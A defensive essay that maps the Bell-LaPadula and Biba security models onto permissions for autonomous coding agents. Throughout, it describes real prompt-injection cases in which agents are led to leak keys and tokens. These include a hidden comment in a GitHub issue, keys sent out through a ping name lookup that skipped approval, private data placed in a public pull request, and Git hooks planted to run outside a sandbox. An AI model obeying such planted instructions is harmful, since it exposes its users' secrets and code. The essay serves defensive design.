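# Confidentiality and integrity as separate policies for autonomous coding agents

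## What a coding agent reads and changes, and the two ways it can do harm

A coding agent is a language model that works on software in a loop, calling tools that read and edit files, run shell commands and use the network. Programmers give these agents whole jobs, such as finding the cause of a bug, writing the fix, running the tests and proposing the change to colleagues. An agent needs much of a programmer's access to do this work, and that access lets it do harm in two ways. It can leak information, for instance by sending a password to a stranger, and it can corrupt files, code and data.

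Computer security has treated leaks and corruption as separate problems since the 1970s, when researchers wrote a separate set of formal rules to prevent each. It is still an open design question whether a coding agent's permissions should be divided the same way, with a different default rule for each harm.

### The loop, its tools and its restraints

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The agent program puts the user's request into a prompt, which is the text the model receives, and queries the model. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the program runs the tool, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model returns a final message, and a single user request can take hundreds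 of tool calls.

Appending is the important step for security because whatever the agent reads becomes part of the text the model uses to produce its next action.

Some of the agent's tools read files and others edit them. A shell tool runs typed commands, which lets the agent start any program on the machine. Web tools search and fetch pages. Connectors link the agent to outside services such as GitHub, where many software projects keep and discuss their code. Many connectors follow a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, breaks a request to fix failing tests into six steps: run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. According to the guide, the agent can use the shell to run any command that its user could.

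Sandboxes and approval requests are two common restraints on coding agents. A sandbox uses the operating system to fix in advance which files and network addresses a program can reach. An approval request holds an action until a person or a second model allows it. Both have gaps. Bolin explains that the Codex sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex provides, and connectors must supply their own guardrails. Approval requests work only as long as somebody reads them, and products differ in when they require approval.

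### Confidentiality, integrity and labels

Confidentiality means that information reaches only those allowed to read it. Integrity means that data and programs change only in proper ways and only through sources trusted to change them. A coding agent can break confidentiality alone by leaking a key without changing any file, or integrity alone by deleting a database without revealing its contents to anyone outside.

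Formal accounts of confidentiality and integrity use the terms "subject" and "object". A subject is an active program or user, and an object is a thing it reads or changes, such as a file. The coding agent and every program it starts are subjects. A label on data or a program records how secret and how trusted it is. In the simplest scheme, the confidentiality label is either secret (H) or public (L), and the integrity label is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U). "Untrusted" means that somebody without the authority to direct the work could have written the text, not that the text is malicious or false.

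Access control, the older and more common kind of protection, determines whether a subject may access an object. It doesn't control what happens to the data after access is granted. Information-flow control attaches labels to data, carries them along as programs use the data, and checks them before an effect takes place. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google and several universities and companies, classifies sandboxing as access control because a sandbox controls whether an agent gets information but not how the agent then uses it.

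*Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) points out that fetching a page from a public address is normally harmless, unless the address itself contains confidential data. A list of permitted sites cannot make this distinction, because it either allows all requests to a site, including those that leak data, or blocks them all, including the harmless ones.

### Instructions planted in data

Anyone with a GitHub account can file an issue (a bug report or request) in a public project. When an agent reads the issue, its text enters the same prompt as the user's request. An attacker can exploit this through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material the agent reads to divert it from the user's task. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a software security foundation, gives an example in which a developer asks the agent to "fix issue #123" and the agent follows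 instructions hidden in the issue.

Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, found a live example in the public project for Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. An issue from July 2026 looked to a maintainer like an ordinary report about keys with special characters in them. Its raw text also contained an HTML comment, which GitHub never displays but an agent receives in full. The comment addressed the project's duplicate-finding agent by name and told it to copy an access token, in encoded form, into a variable that resembled the agent's normal output. Any later step that printed the variable would have leaked the token, and the encoding would have prevented GitHub from automatically masking it.

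Language models have trouble telling instructions from data. Databases had a similar problem, SQL injection, in which attackers typed database commands into web forms and poorly written programs ran them. Programmers fixed it with parameterised queries, which pass the user's text in a slot that the database never executes. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an essay from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, that language models have no such slot. A model predicts the next token, a fragment of text, from all the tokens before it, whoever wrote them. Training and delimiters can make it favour one source over another, but the underlying mechanism still doesn't separate instructions from data. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", a privileged helper that a less privileged party may always be able to misdirect, and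 advises designers to limit what the whole system can do.

Ignoring every instruction in the data would not solve the problem either. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) observe in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that an agent has to take direction from what it reads: tool documentation changes its behaviour by design, and an agent summarising one issue may rightly go on to a second that the first depends on. A good bug report contains steps to reproduce the bug, and the agent should usually follow them even though a stranger wrote them.

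Models have become much harder to attack with prompt injection. VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's February 2026 test results, reported that all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 in a constrained coding environment failed. When the same model operated a graphical screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that by July 2026 attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts in a general test, and in none of 129 browser scenarios.

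Real-world attacks also seem rare. Nakibly and Babo searched about 143 million issues, comments and proposed changes for hidden text and found 43 attacks on other people's agents, or about one in 3.3 million items. When they replayed those attacks offline, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them.

So the chance that any given issue hijacks a strong model is small, but permissions still have to account for it. Attackers choose their targets (more than half of the 43 targeted maintainers' own agents) and can try again, and the measured rates vary enormously with the setting. Some harm also happens without an attacker. *AI Coding Agents Expose 13,000 Internal Images on GitHub* (Ticong, 2026) describes agents that used public workarounds to share screenshots.

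### One bug fix and four actions

A company might keep its source code in a private GitHub repository (a project's store of files and their history) and collect bug reports in a public one. A customer files an issue reporting that the program crashes on start, and a developer asks the agent to fix it.

The agent reads the issue and a documentation page for a library that the program uses, both of which are untrusted and public. It also reads the source code and a file named .env, which holds the program's keys for outside services. Both of these are trusted and secret. Developers usually tell Git, which records versions of the code, to ignore .env, but OWASP warns that this does not stop an agent from reading the file.

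The agent can take four actions. It can edit source files. It can also edit a Git hook, a small program that Git runs automatically at certain moments, such as before it records a change. Finally, it can fetch a public web address and open a pull request (a proposal to merge its changes) in either repository.

| Action | Threat to confidentiality | Threat to integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a source file | Only later, if a key copied into the file leaves with it | Yes: a flaw or back door enters the program |
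| Edit a Git hook | Only later, when the hook runs and can send data | Yes: planted code runs by itself |
| Fetch a public web address | Yes: the address can carry secrets out | Little directly, though the reply brings in more untrusted text |
| Open a pull request | Yes, if outsiders can read it | Yes: colleagues may merge bad code |

A fetch is a form of egress, which is any sending of data out of the agent's environment, even though it looks like reading. Whoever runs the server sees the requested address, so an agent that puts a key at the end of the address gives them the key. Simpler commands can also send data out. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Claude Code in which a prompt hidden in a code file led the agent to read keys from a .env file and pass them to `ping`, a command that checks whether a machine answers. `ping` first looks up the machine's name,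 and that lookup carried the keys to the attacker's server. Claude Code asked for approval before many commands that could send data out, but by mistake it did not ask before `ping`.

In Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), researchers caused a similar leak through a pull request. They planted an issue in a public repository and asked an agent running Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues. The agent read the owner's private repositories and put what it found, including a salary and a plan to move to South America, into a public pull request. The connector had no bug. The researchers used Claude Desktop, which asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs noted that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. Levi's *GitLost* (2026) reported much the same leak through Agentic Workflows, GitHub's feature for running agents on a project. GitHub (2025)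 had warned that attackers can use public issues to trick agents into pasting credentials into connector calls.

In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, a commentary on the Invariant Labs attack, Willison calls the conditions for the attack the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a way to send information out. The bug fix has all three. Together they allow leaks, but removing one does not prevent corruption, since an agent with no secrets to read and no network can still write a harmful Git hook.

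*CVE-2026-26268* (2026), an entry in the vulnerability records of Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes such a case in the code editor Cursor. In versions before 2.5, an injected agent could write to Git's settings, including its hooks, and Git would then run the planted code outside the sandbox without any action by the user. That code could read and send whatever the sandbox had kept from the agent, so an integrity failure can become a confidentiality failure some hours later. OWASP lists many other files that run automatically, including package install scripts and build and deployment workflows.

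Least privilege is the principle that a program gets only the permissions its task requires. Christodorescu and colleagues work through a task simpler than the bug fix, posting a comment on one numbered issue. For that task, least privilege allows the agent only to open the issue and write in its comment box. Nobody can list in advance everything the bug fix must read, because finding the relevant files is much of the work. The changes are easier to list, since the fix only has to edit a few source files and open one pull request in the private repository, and it never requires a new Git hook.

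That seems to favour letting the agent read widely but change little. Wide reading puts the keys into the prompt, though, so the strict rule then has to apply to what the agent sends. Some mistakes are also easier to undo than others. Claude Code takes a snapshot of each file before editing it, so the user can restore the earlier version, but Anthropic notes that snapshots don't cover actions on remote systems. Similarly, the shell that Kim and colleagues built can keep file changes separate until someone approves them, but it has to check a network request before it goes out.

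The job itself also requires some data flows. Kim and colleagues state two policies for agents. The confidentiality policy lets data leave only if every recipient may read it. The bug fix can nearly meet this requirement; the difficult case is when the agent looks up a documentation page after reading secret code. The integrity policy allows an action only if the model's decision to take it rests entirely on trusted inputs. Applied to every edit, this policy forbids the job, because the agent is supposed to change the company's code in response to a stranger's report.

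Some developers already write separate rules for confidentiality and integrity. *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (2026), a study of instruction files for GitHub's Agentic Workflows, quotes one that tells the agent to treat issue text as untrusted, and another that lets the agent use a person's maintainer status privately but never reveal it in a public comment. These rules are part of the prompt, so they work only if the model obeys them. Designers of rules enforced outside the model have to decide whether the default for reading and sending data should differ from the default for making changes, given that one planted instruction can direct the agent to do harm in both ways and a single changed Git hook can leak data.

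## Bell-LaPadula: rules against leaks, and why they were hard to live with

The first formal rules against leaks grew out of a military computing problem. Military documents carry a classification (Unclassified, Confidential, Secret or Top Secret), and each person's clearance sets the highest classification they may read. In the late 1960s, American defence agencies began to move from machines that ran batches of jobs inside locked vaults to time-sharing systems, which many people use at once from separate terminals. People with different clearances would then be using the same machine.

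*The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015), a history by one of the participants, describes two Air Force units that wanted people with different levels of clearance to share a computer. The Military Airlift Command mostly carried unclassified cargo and passengers but occasionally flew classified missions, and it wanted staff without clearances to use the same mainframe. A computing centre in the Pentagon wanted programmers with Secret clearances to build models that analysts would run on Top Secret data. The alternative was to use separate machines. More than a dozen times a day, Paul Karger, who then worked for the Air Force, had to log off a Confidential system, cross a yard, show a pass to an armed guard and log on to a Secret system. In 1972 an expert panel estimated that the lack of secure shared machines cost $100 million a year.

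The main fear was the Trojan horse, a program that does a useful job while secretly doing something else. Someone without a clearance could write a tool and leave it where a colleague with a Secret clearance would run it. The tool would run with the colleague's rights, so it could read Secret files and copy them to a place its author could read. Checking who may read each file does not prevent this, because the colleague may read everything the tool opens. Prompt injection works in much the same way. A stranger who cannot read the company's .env file can put instructions in an issue, and the agent that reads the issue has access to the file.

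### The two properties

The 1972 panel proposed a small component, the reference monitor, that would check every access, resist tampering and be simple enough to analyse completely. Such a monitor needs a policy to enforce, and David Bell and Leonard LaPadula wrote one at MITRE, a research corporation that advised the Air Force.

*Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973) models a computer as a series of states. Each state records which subjects currently have access to which objects, which permissions each subject holds, and the level of every subject and object. A level combines a classification with a set of categories, such as the projects a person needs to know about. One level dominates another if its classification is at least as secret and its categories include all of the other's. Secret with the category Crypto and Secret with the category Nuclear do not dominate each other,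 but they have a join, the least level that dominates both, which is Secret with both categories. A lattice is an ordering in which any two levels have a join and a greatest lower bound.

The 1973 volume has a rule about clearances but none about writing secrets into less secret files. Near the end, Bell and LaPadula warn that a subject with permission to append to a file could add material more secret than the file's label allows. They closed this gap in later volumes with the *-property (pronounced "star property").

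The finished model gives each subject two levels. Its clearance limits what it may ever read. Its current level is the level it is working at now, which its clearance must dominate. The distinction lets a general with a Top Secret clearance log in at the Unclassified level to write an Unclassified memo. McLean's short 1985 paper *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula* gives the conditions for a subject s and an object o. In the table, ≥ means "dominates".

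| Access | Simple security property | *-property |
|---|---|---|
| Read | clearance(s) ≥ level(o) | current(s) ≥ level(o) |
| Append | No condition | level(o) ≥ current(s) |
| Read-write | clearance(s) ≥ level(o) | current(s) = level(o) |

"Append" here means altering an object without viewing it. Read-write access must meet the conditions for both reading and altering, so the two levels must be equal. Programmers often shorten the two properties to "no read up, no write down". A third property requires that an ordinary permission table also allow the access.

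The *-property is the defence against Trojan horses. It restricts the program no matter who runs it, so a tool that has opened a Secret file at the Secret level cannot write to an Unclassified one.

### A system that starts secure stays secure

Bell and LaPadula proved that a system obeying their rules never reaches an insecure state. In the 1973 version, a state is secure if the clearance of every subject dominates the level of every object it currently has access to. Suppose that levels never change and the system grants a new access only if it meets this condition. Each access in the next state is either an old one, which still meets the condition, or a new one, which the system has just checked. The next state is therefore secure, and by induction so are all later ones. The full model's Basic Security Theorem extends the argument to the *-property and the permission table.

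The theorem is less reassuring than it sounds. In the 1985 paper, McLean replaced the *-property with roughly its reverse, so that programs could write to objects less secret than themselves. He proved the same theorem for this system, even though it could copy secrets into the *Washington Post*. The induction works for any property that the system checks at every step, so it cannot show that the property is the right one. McLean granted that Bell and LaPadula did not seem to have claimed otherwise, but other people had used the theorem to argue for adopting the model.

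### The bug fix under these rules

The bug fix needs only two levels, secret and public. The agent has a secret clearance because it must read the source code. It starts with its current level at public and reads the issue and the documentation page. It must then close any connection through which it could write to a public place before it raises its current level to secret and opens the source code and the .env file.

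| Action | Type of access | At public level | At secret level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a saved copy of the issue | Read, public | Allowed | Allowed |
| Read the source code or .env | Read, secret | Refused | Allowed |
| Edit a source file | Read-write, secret | Refused | Allowed |
| Change a Git hook without reading it | Append, secret | Allowed | Allowed |
| Fetch a public web address | Append, public, then read | Allowed | Refused |
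| Open a pull request in the private repository | Append, secret | Allowed | Allowed |
| Open a pull request in the public repository | Append, public | Allowed | Refused |

After reading .env, the agent can still finish the fix and propose it inside the company. It can't reply to the customer or open a pull request in the public repository, even if the text contains nothing secret. It can't look up another documentation page either, because fetching a page also sends data out.

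These refusals would have stopped the attack in which an agent put a salary into a public pull request. They would also have stopped the `ping` attack if the system counted a name lookup as a write. But they also block a harmless search for an error message.

A coding agent that reads a key from a .env file still has the key in its prompt after closing the file. McLean (1987), in *Reasoning About Security Models*, pointed out that the Bell-LaPadula model is unclear about what a program remembers. If a program has no memory, the *-property is stricter than necessary, since only the files open at that moment could leak. If it has a memory, letting it lower its current level after closing a secret file is dangerous. The agent's prompt is a memory, so the agent could return safely to the public level only by starting again with a prompt that contains nothing secret.

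### No protection against corruption

The same table shows that a public-level program may alter a secret file. The *-property allows appending whenever the object's level dominates the subject's, and in the model appending includes any change made without reading the file, even overwriting all of it. A public-level program could wipe the company's source code or plant commands in a Git hook without breaking either property. At the secret level, the agent can edit every source file in the private repository, so the rules would not stop it from following a planted instruction to add a back door.

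The permission table could forbid some of these changes, but it gives little protection when the agent runs with all of its user's permissions.

Bell and LaPadula's 1973 volume lists preserving the integrity of information among the further requirements a designer might add. Some later systems tightened the *-property so that programs could write only at their own level. That stops public-level programs from writing to secret files, but it doesn't stop a program from corrupting files at its own level, where the bug fix happens. Kenneth Biba's 1975 rules protect integrity by reversing the model's rules.

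### System Z and changes of label

Both properties compare labels, so the protection they give depends on who can change the labels. McLean showed this in 1987 with an imaginary computer called System Z. Whenever a subject asks for any kind of access to an object, System Z moves every subject and object to the least secret level, records the permission and grants the request. All the labels are then equal, so every access satisfies both properties and every state is secure by Bell and LaPadula's definition, even though anyone can read anything.

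The 1973 volume already contained a hint of the problem. Bell and LaPadula proved a second version of their theorem, in which a system can raise clearances and lower the classifications of objects as it runs and still meet their definition of security.

McLean concluded that a definition of security must restrict the steps between states as well as the states themselves. Good (1986), in *The Foundations of Computer Security*, reports that several people who had seen System Z in an online forum dismissed it as "stupid" and "bizarre". Good agreed with McLean, arguing that the fault lay in a widely accepted definition that certified such a system as secure.

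Others replied that the model had an unstated principle of tranquility, which prohibits changing the level of an object in use. McLean answered that the standard 1976 account of the model never mentions tranquility and includes an example rule that violates it. He also thought a model with no exceptions to tranquility would be too restrictive to be practical.

Bell (1988), in *Concerning "Modeling" of Computer Security*, accepted that System Z meets the definition but denied that this is a flaw. He argued that the model covers only clearances, need-to-know and the flow of information between levels, and that designers who want more can add it. Tranquility was one such addition, and he pointed out that it had appeared in the 1973 volume. He distinguished strong tranquility, under which the levels of objects never change after the system starts, from weak tranquility, under which they change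 only when a subject with the authority to change them explicitly requests it.

Bell also gave a case in which relabelling everything is right. A computer that forward observers carry on their backs must destroy its sensitive data if the enemy is about to capture it. The computer overwrites every file and then marks the empty files Unclassified.

This example is a good argument against banning relabelling altogether, but it also supports McLean. As Bell notes, the model isn't detailed enough to show the overwriting, so the observers' computer, which has erased its secrets, looks the same in the model as System Z, which has published them. Telling them apart requires a rule about who may relabel and when. Such a rule is essential for a coding agent because, if the agent could change labels, a planted instruction could make it mark .env as public and then send the file out without violating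 either property.

McLean tried to write such a rule. His version allows a label to change only if all current accesses remain legitimate and nothing else changes in the same step. He was not satisfied, because it still lets the system lower a file's classification whenever nobody has the file open. He suggested that there may be no single definition of a secure system and that designers should work out what security means for each application.

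### The high-water mark and label creep

A system also needs a way to label new files. In 1969, before Bell and LaPadula began publishing, Weissman, in *Security controls in the ADEPT-50 time-sharing system*, described an automatic method. ADEPT-50 kept a running record for each job, updating it whenever the job opened a file:

- new classification mark = the more secret of the old mark and the file's classification
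- new category mark = the old categories together with the file's categories

The two marks together are the join of the labels of all the files the job has opened. Weissman called this the high-water mark, after the ring that water leaves around a bathtub. ADEPT-50 labeled every new file the job created with this mark. Weissman reported that the method rarely labels a file as less secret than it should be, but tends to overclassify files created late in a job. For example, a lunch menu created after the job has opened a Top Secret file would be labeled Top Secret.

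According to Weissman's equations, a job in ADEPT-50 could open any file at or below its own level, for reading or writing. Existing files kept their labels, so a job that had read secrets could still write them into an old unclassified file.

One way to close the hole is to raise the labels of existing files too, but then shared files become more and more secret. Suppose someone writing a Confidential document looks up a word in an Unclassified dictionary, which makes the dictionary Confidential. It becomes Secret when the author of a Secret report checks a spelling, and Top Secret when somebody uses it for the daily intelligence briefing. The first writer can no longer open it, although its contents have not changed. This is label creep, the steady growth of restrictions on a program or file as it takes on the labels of everything it has interacted with.

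Fixing the labels of existing files and letting only the running program's level rise keeps the dictionary's label from creeping up, as long as the *-property prevents writing down. The program's level creeps up instead. If it reads a file marked Secret Crypto and then one marked Secret Nuclear, its level becomes Secret Crypto Nuclear, and it can no longer write to the temporary file it created at Secret Crypto. Programmers had to rewrite ordinary software to cope with losing access in the middle of a task. Without great care, either everything ended up at the most secret level or the system split into thousands of tiny compartments that could not communicate. Many designers eventually took the categories out of the mandatory rules and handled them with ordinary permissions. As a coding agent reads, its context label rises in the same way.

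### Trusted subjects

Organisations sometimes have to move information from a more secret level to a less secret one. An intelligence analyst may edit a Top Secret document down to a Secret version, but the *-property prevents the word processor from saving the result as Secret. The bug fix raises the same problem on a smaller scale. The company wants to tell the customer that the crash is fixed, but by then the agent has read secret files, so the *-property forbids it to send the message.

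The model handles these cases with trusted subjects, which are exempt from the *-property. According to Bell, they were introduced after difficulties with MITRE's prototype of a secure Unix system showed that the original property was too simple for real use. The designer lists the subjects that the property restricts, and any subject left off the list may write down. The model has no test for whether an exempt program deserves its exemption. A proof that the rest of the system obeys the rules doesn't cover what the word processor puts into the Secret version.

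Electronic mail made the problem hard to avoid. Someone who opens a Secret message and then answers an Unclassified one is writing down, and people who handle mail do this all day. Lipner reports that the Naval Research Laboratory's Military Message Experiment found a system based on Bell-LaPadula almost unusable for mail at several classification levels, and hard to use securely. According to him, nobody could work with a system that allowed no exceptions to the rules, yet each exception weakened the guarantee the rules were meant to give.

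One answer is to keep the exempt programs few and small, and to examine them by other means. Another is to write rules for the particular job. McLean and two colleagues had done this for military messages, and McLean suggested following that example by adding a security officer and specific roles, such as one for downgrading documents.

Either approach is better than exempting the coding agent. An exempt agent could send the customer a harmless reply, but a planted instruction could also cause it to send the keys. The exemption would be safer with a person, or with a small program that can send only a fixed message such as "fixed in the next release".

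### Covert channels

The rules cover only accesses that the system recognises as reading or writing. A covert channel carries information by some other means. For example, a secret-level program could keep the processor busy in a prearranged pattern, and a public-level program could decode the pattern from the delays in its own work. Neither program needs to open a forbidden file. Designers look for such channels and try to close them or slow them down, but can rarely be sure of finding them all.

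### What happened to the multilevel systems

Multilevel systems hold data at several levels for people with different clearances. The US Department of Defense spent several billion dollars on research into them between about 1980 and 2005. It also tried to create a market for them, and in 1983 it published criteria for evaluating commercial products, known as the Orange Book after its cover. The classes ran from D, the least secure, through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1. Classes B1 and above required labels and a rule against writing data down to a lower level.

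Few systems reached B2 or above, although manufacturers had been expected to start at C2, move quickly to B1 and then build the stronger systems. Lipner recounts that by 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems had passed at B2 or above. Lipner's figures for 1984 to 1998 add up to 76 evaluations, including repeats for the same products, and only 15 were at B2 or above. Digital Equipment, a large computer maker, cancelled a high-security evaluation in 1990 because it saw too small a market. IBM built a B2 version of the Xenix operating system and then gave it away.

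The model was only partly to blame. Lipner also describes evaluators who demanded more documentation than manufacturers had expected and interpreted the criteria in ways the manufacturers found opaque. Commercial customers neither needed nor wanted mandatory labels. Informal reports did suggest that the controls were useful at the Pentagon computing centre, where Secret-cleared programmers used a machine that also held Top Secret data, but that arrangement was much more limited than electronic mail.

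The Royal Air Force's Logistics Information Technology System is another mixed case. The project ran from 1989 to 1999, cost £500 million and was supposed to manage the stores of 80 bases in a single system. It had two levels, Restricted for supplies such as jet fuel and boot polish, and Secret for special stores such as nuclear bombs. The builders began with two databases joined by a one-way link. Costs rose as the requirements kept changing, a problem that can also ruin large projects without labels. One change was the relaxation of classification rules after the Cold War. The builders then found that almost all the Secret information had stopped changing, so the air force put it on a CD locked in a safe.

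As hardware grew cheaper, military users largely settled on a similar kind of separation. Each machine handles data at a single level, so it can run ordinary commercial software and doesn't need to label its data. One-way links called data diodes carry information from the less secret machines to the more secret ones, and a switch lets one person use the same keyboard and screen with both.

Reliable delivery over these links requires the secret side to acknowledge each message, and the timing of the acknowledgements can form a covert channel. The Naval Research Laboratory built a device called the Pump that stores messages temporarily and randomises the timing of the acknowledgements to limit how much information can leak back.

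Separate machines enforce the rule against writing down without relying on every program to handle labels correctly. They don't stop harmful material from moving up to the secret machine. An issue with planted instructions can pass through a data diode like any other file. An agent on the secret machine would have no outbound connection for sending the keys, but it could still follow the instructions and damage the code.

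## Biba: rules against corruption, and what systems kept of them

Kenneth Biba wrote his integrity rules at MITRE for a planned secure version of Multics, a large time-sharing system. He thought the military's security rules covered only half the problem, because they left out integrity. In *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems*, Biba (1977) used a database of transport routes between American states to show why a second policy was necessary. Many programs of no military importance consult the routes, but in a national emergency the programs that plan military logistics depend on them. The database therefore has to be "observable by everyone" and "modifiable by no one".

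No single Bell-LaPadula level lets everyone read the routes while restricting who can change them. If the routes are Unclassified, everyone can read them, but the *-property also lets Unclassified programs write to them, so anybody's program may alter them. Making the routes Secret is worse, because most of the people who need them can no longer read them, and the *-property still lets an Unclassified program append to the file. The stricter *-property, which allows writing only at a program's own level, would prevent those appends, but the routes have to stay Unclassified to be useful.

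Shared programs raise the same problem. Every user should be able to run a route-finding routine in a common library, but anyone who sabotages the routine also sabotages the logistics program that calls it. Open-source code is a current example, since anyone may download it but only its maintainers should be able to change it.

Biba didn't think that people needed separate ratings for confidentiality and integrity. He reasoned that somebody trusted not to leak information is unlikely to sabotage it, and wrote that "Human behavior cannot be so neatly divided." Data does need both ratings, because disclosing the transport routes does no harm but altering them could do a great deal. The same division suits a coding agent fairly well. A planted instruction makes the agent less trustworthy in both respects, but the files it handles need separate ratings. A published install script has to stay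 correct but needs no secrecy. A debugging log full of customers' names has to stay secret, though a garbled copy would do little damage.

### The three policies

Biba gave every subject and object an integrity level. An object's level reflects how much damage an improper change to it could do. A subject's level depends on how far its user can be trusted and how much access its task requires. The levels can also include compartments, such as logistics or budget control, so they form a lattice. Trusted and untrusted are enough levels to begin with for the bug fix.

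Biba's model has three kinds of access: reading an object, changing an object, and invoking another subject, which means asking another program to do something. Running a program counts as reading it, because the computer takes its instructions from the file. An agent that runs a downloaded install script has therefore read untrusted data.

The table gives the conditions for a subject s, an object o and a second subject t. The function i gives the integrity level, and ≥ means "is at least as trusted as".

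| Access | Strict integrity | Low-water mark | Ring policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| s reads o | i(o) ≥ i(s) | Always allowed, but i(s) then becomes min(i(s), i(o)) | Always allowed |
| s changes o | i(s) ≥ i(o) | i(s) ≥ i(o) | i(s) ≥ i(o) |
| s invokes t | i(s) ≥ i(t) | i(s) ≥ i(t) | i(s) ≥ i(t) |

Under all three policies, a subject may change only what is at or below its own level of trust. The rule about invoking stops an untrusted program from getting around this by having a trusted one make the change. The policies differ only in their rules for reading.

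Strict integrity is Bell-LaPadula turned upside down: a subject may not read anything less trusted than itself.

The low-water mark lets the subject read anything but lowers its level to match the least trusted thing it has read. In the table, "min" means the greatest lower bound of the two levels, which is the less trusted one when there are only two values. The idea comes from the high-water mark in ADEPT-50, but Biba closed that system's gap by checking every change against the subject's current level.

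The ring policy is named after a protection mechanism in the Multics hardware. It lets a subject read anything, and the levels of subjects and objects stay fixed for as long as they exist, whatever a subject reads.

### Whether untrusted data can reach trusted objects

One program may read a file and write another, which a second program reads before writing a third, and so on. Biba called this an information transfer path, and he proved that under strict integrity and the low-water mark the last object on such a path is never more trusted than the first.

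The proof needs only one step, which then repeats. Suppose a subject s reads object o₁ and then changes object o₂. Under strict integrity:

- the reading was legal, so i(o₁) ≥ i(s)
- the change was legal, so i(s) ≥ i(o₂)
- therefore i(o₁) ≥ i(o₂)

The next subject on the path reads o₂ and changes o₃, so i(o₂) ≥ i(o₃) by the same reasoning, and so on to the end of the path.

Under the low-water mark, the first line holds for a different reason. The subject may have started out more trusted than o₁, but reading o₁ lowered it to o₁'s level or below, so i(o₁) ≥ i(s) is true by the time it makes the change. The rest follows. A change the subject made before reading o₁ could not have carried any of o₁'s data.

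Under the ring policy, the first line is missing. The subject's level is still at least that of o₂, but nothing connects it to the level of o₁. A trusted program can therefore read an untrusted file and copy it into a trusted one without breaking a rule. The policy stops untrusted programs from changing trusted files directly, but it doesn't stop trusted programs from changing them based on untrusted data. Biba compared this loss to dropping the *-property from the rules against leaks.

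The theorem assumes that somebody has assigned the levels properly. It also does not cover a trusted program that damages files through its own faults. Biba called this an internal threat and left it to program verification.

### The bug fix under the three policies

In the bug fix, the Git hook is trusted, like the source code and the .env file. The public discussion under the issue is untrusted because anybody can post there, and the issue and the documentation page are untrusted too. The agent starts out trusted because the developer launched it. It tries the actions in the order shown.

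| Action | Strict integrity | Low-water mark | Ring policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the issue | Refused | Allowed, and the agent becomes untrusted | Allowed |
| Fetch a documentation page | Refused | Allowed | Allowed |
| Read the source code or .env | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Edit a source file | Allowed | Refused | Allowed |
| Change a Git hook | Allowed | Refused | Allowed |
| Reply to the customer in public | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

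Under strict integrity, the agent can't read the untrusted issue, so the issue can't mislead it, but the agent also can't find out what the bug is. The developer could instead start the agent as untrusted, which would let it read everything but not change anything that matters. Or the developer could read the issue and retype the useful parts, so that the agent learns about the crash only from a trusted source. That works for a short report, but it leaves the developer doing part of the agent's job.

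The low-water mark lets the agent read the issue but then blocks it from writing the Git hook. That would have stopped the attack on Cursor in which an injected agent planted code in Git's settings. It also blocks the agent from writing the fix, because source files and hooks are treated as equally trusted. A company could instead label the agent's working copy of the source untrusted and keep the hooks trusted, so that the agent could write the fix without being able to change the hooks. But running a program counts as reading it, so a developer who runs the tests on the agent's copy also loses trusted status for that session. Someone also has to decide that the fix is good enough to join the trusted code.

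The ring policy, with only two levels, allows everything in the table. An agent that follows an instruction hidden in the issue can edit the hook without breaking a rule. Three levels make the policy more useful. If the hooks are above the agent, the source files at its level and the issue below it, the agent can read the issue and edit the source but not the hooks. It could still put a back door into the source, because the policy protects only what the company places above the agent.

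The last row concerns confidentiality. Under every one of these policies, the agent may read the keys in .env and post them in its reply to the customer. Biba's rules allow trusted data to move to an untrusted place, and leaking the keys does not corrupt them.

### Who checks what the agent reads

The ring policy is the closest of the three to what seems natural for a coding agent, which is to read widely and change little. Under this policy, nothing outside the subject stops corrupting data from getting in, so Biba required the subject to have "internal controls to validate observed data". He also required some kind of program verification to establish that those controls work.

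An ordinary program can often meet this condition. A route planner that reads a distance from a less trusted file can reject anything other than a positive number smaller than the width of the country. A careful reviewer can then show that the file can affect the planner only through that number. The number may still be wrong, but it can't make the planner delete anything.

A language model has no comparable place for the check because it has no slot for text that it will treat only as data, as David C pointed out. Nobody knows how to prove that an issue can influence the fix but nothing else. Test results like those for Claude Opus 4.6 are encouraging evidence about the attacks the testers tried and similar ones, but Biba was asking for an argument that covers every input.

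It is also unclear what counts as a valid bug report. A distance is valid if it has the right form and a plausible size. But a bug report might contain no hidden commands and still include a plausible recommendation that the program stop checking security certificates. The agent has to understand the software to recognise that as bad advice, so validating the report is part of doing the work.

One objection is that human programmers don't meet the condition either. Nobody has verified them, yet they routinely read strangers' reports and then change trusted code. Companies have in effect applied the ring policy to people for decades. If a strong model resists nearly every planted instruction, it may seem unreasonable to demand a proof that no employee could supply.

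The comparison with employees does show that the ring policy can be tolerable without a proof, provided that other people review the changes before they take effect. It is less reassuring about deliberate attacks. An attacker can't rehearse on a particular employee, but can buy access to the same model a company uses, test different wordings in private, and send the one that works to every project that uses the model. A low average failure rate is therefore a poor measure of the company's exposure to such an attacker.

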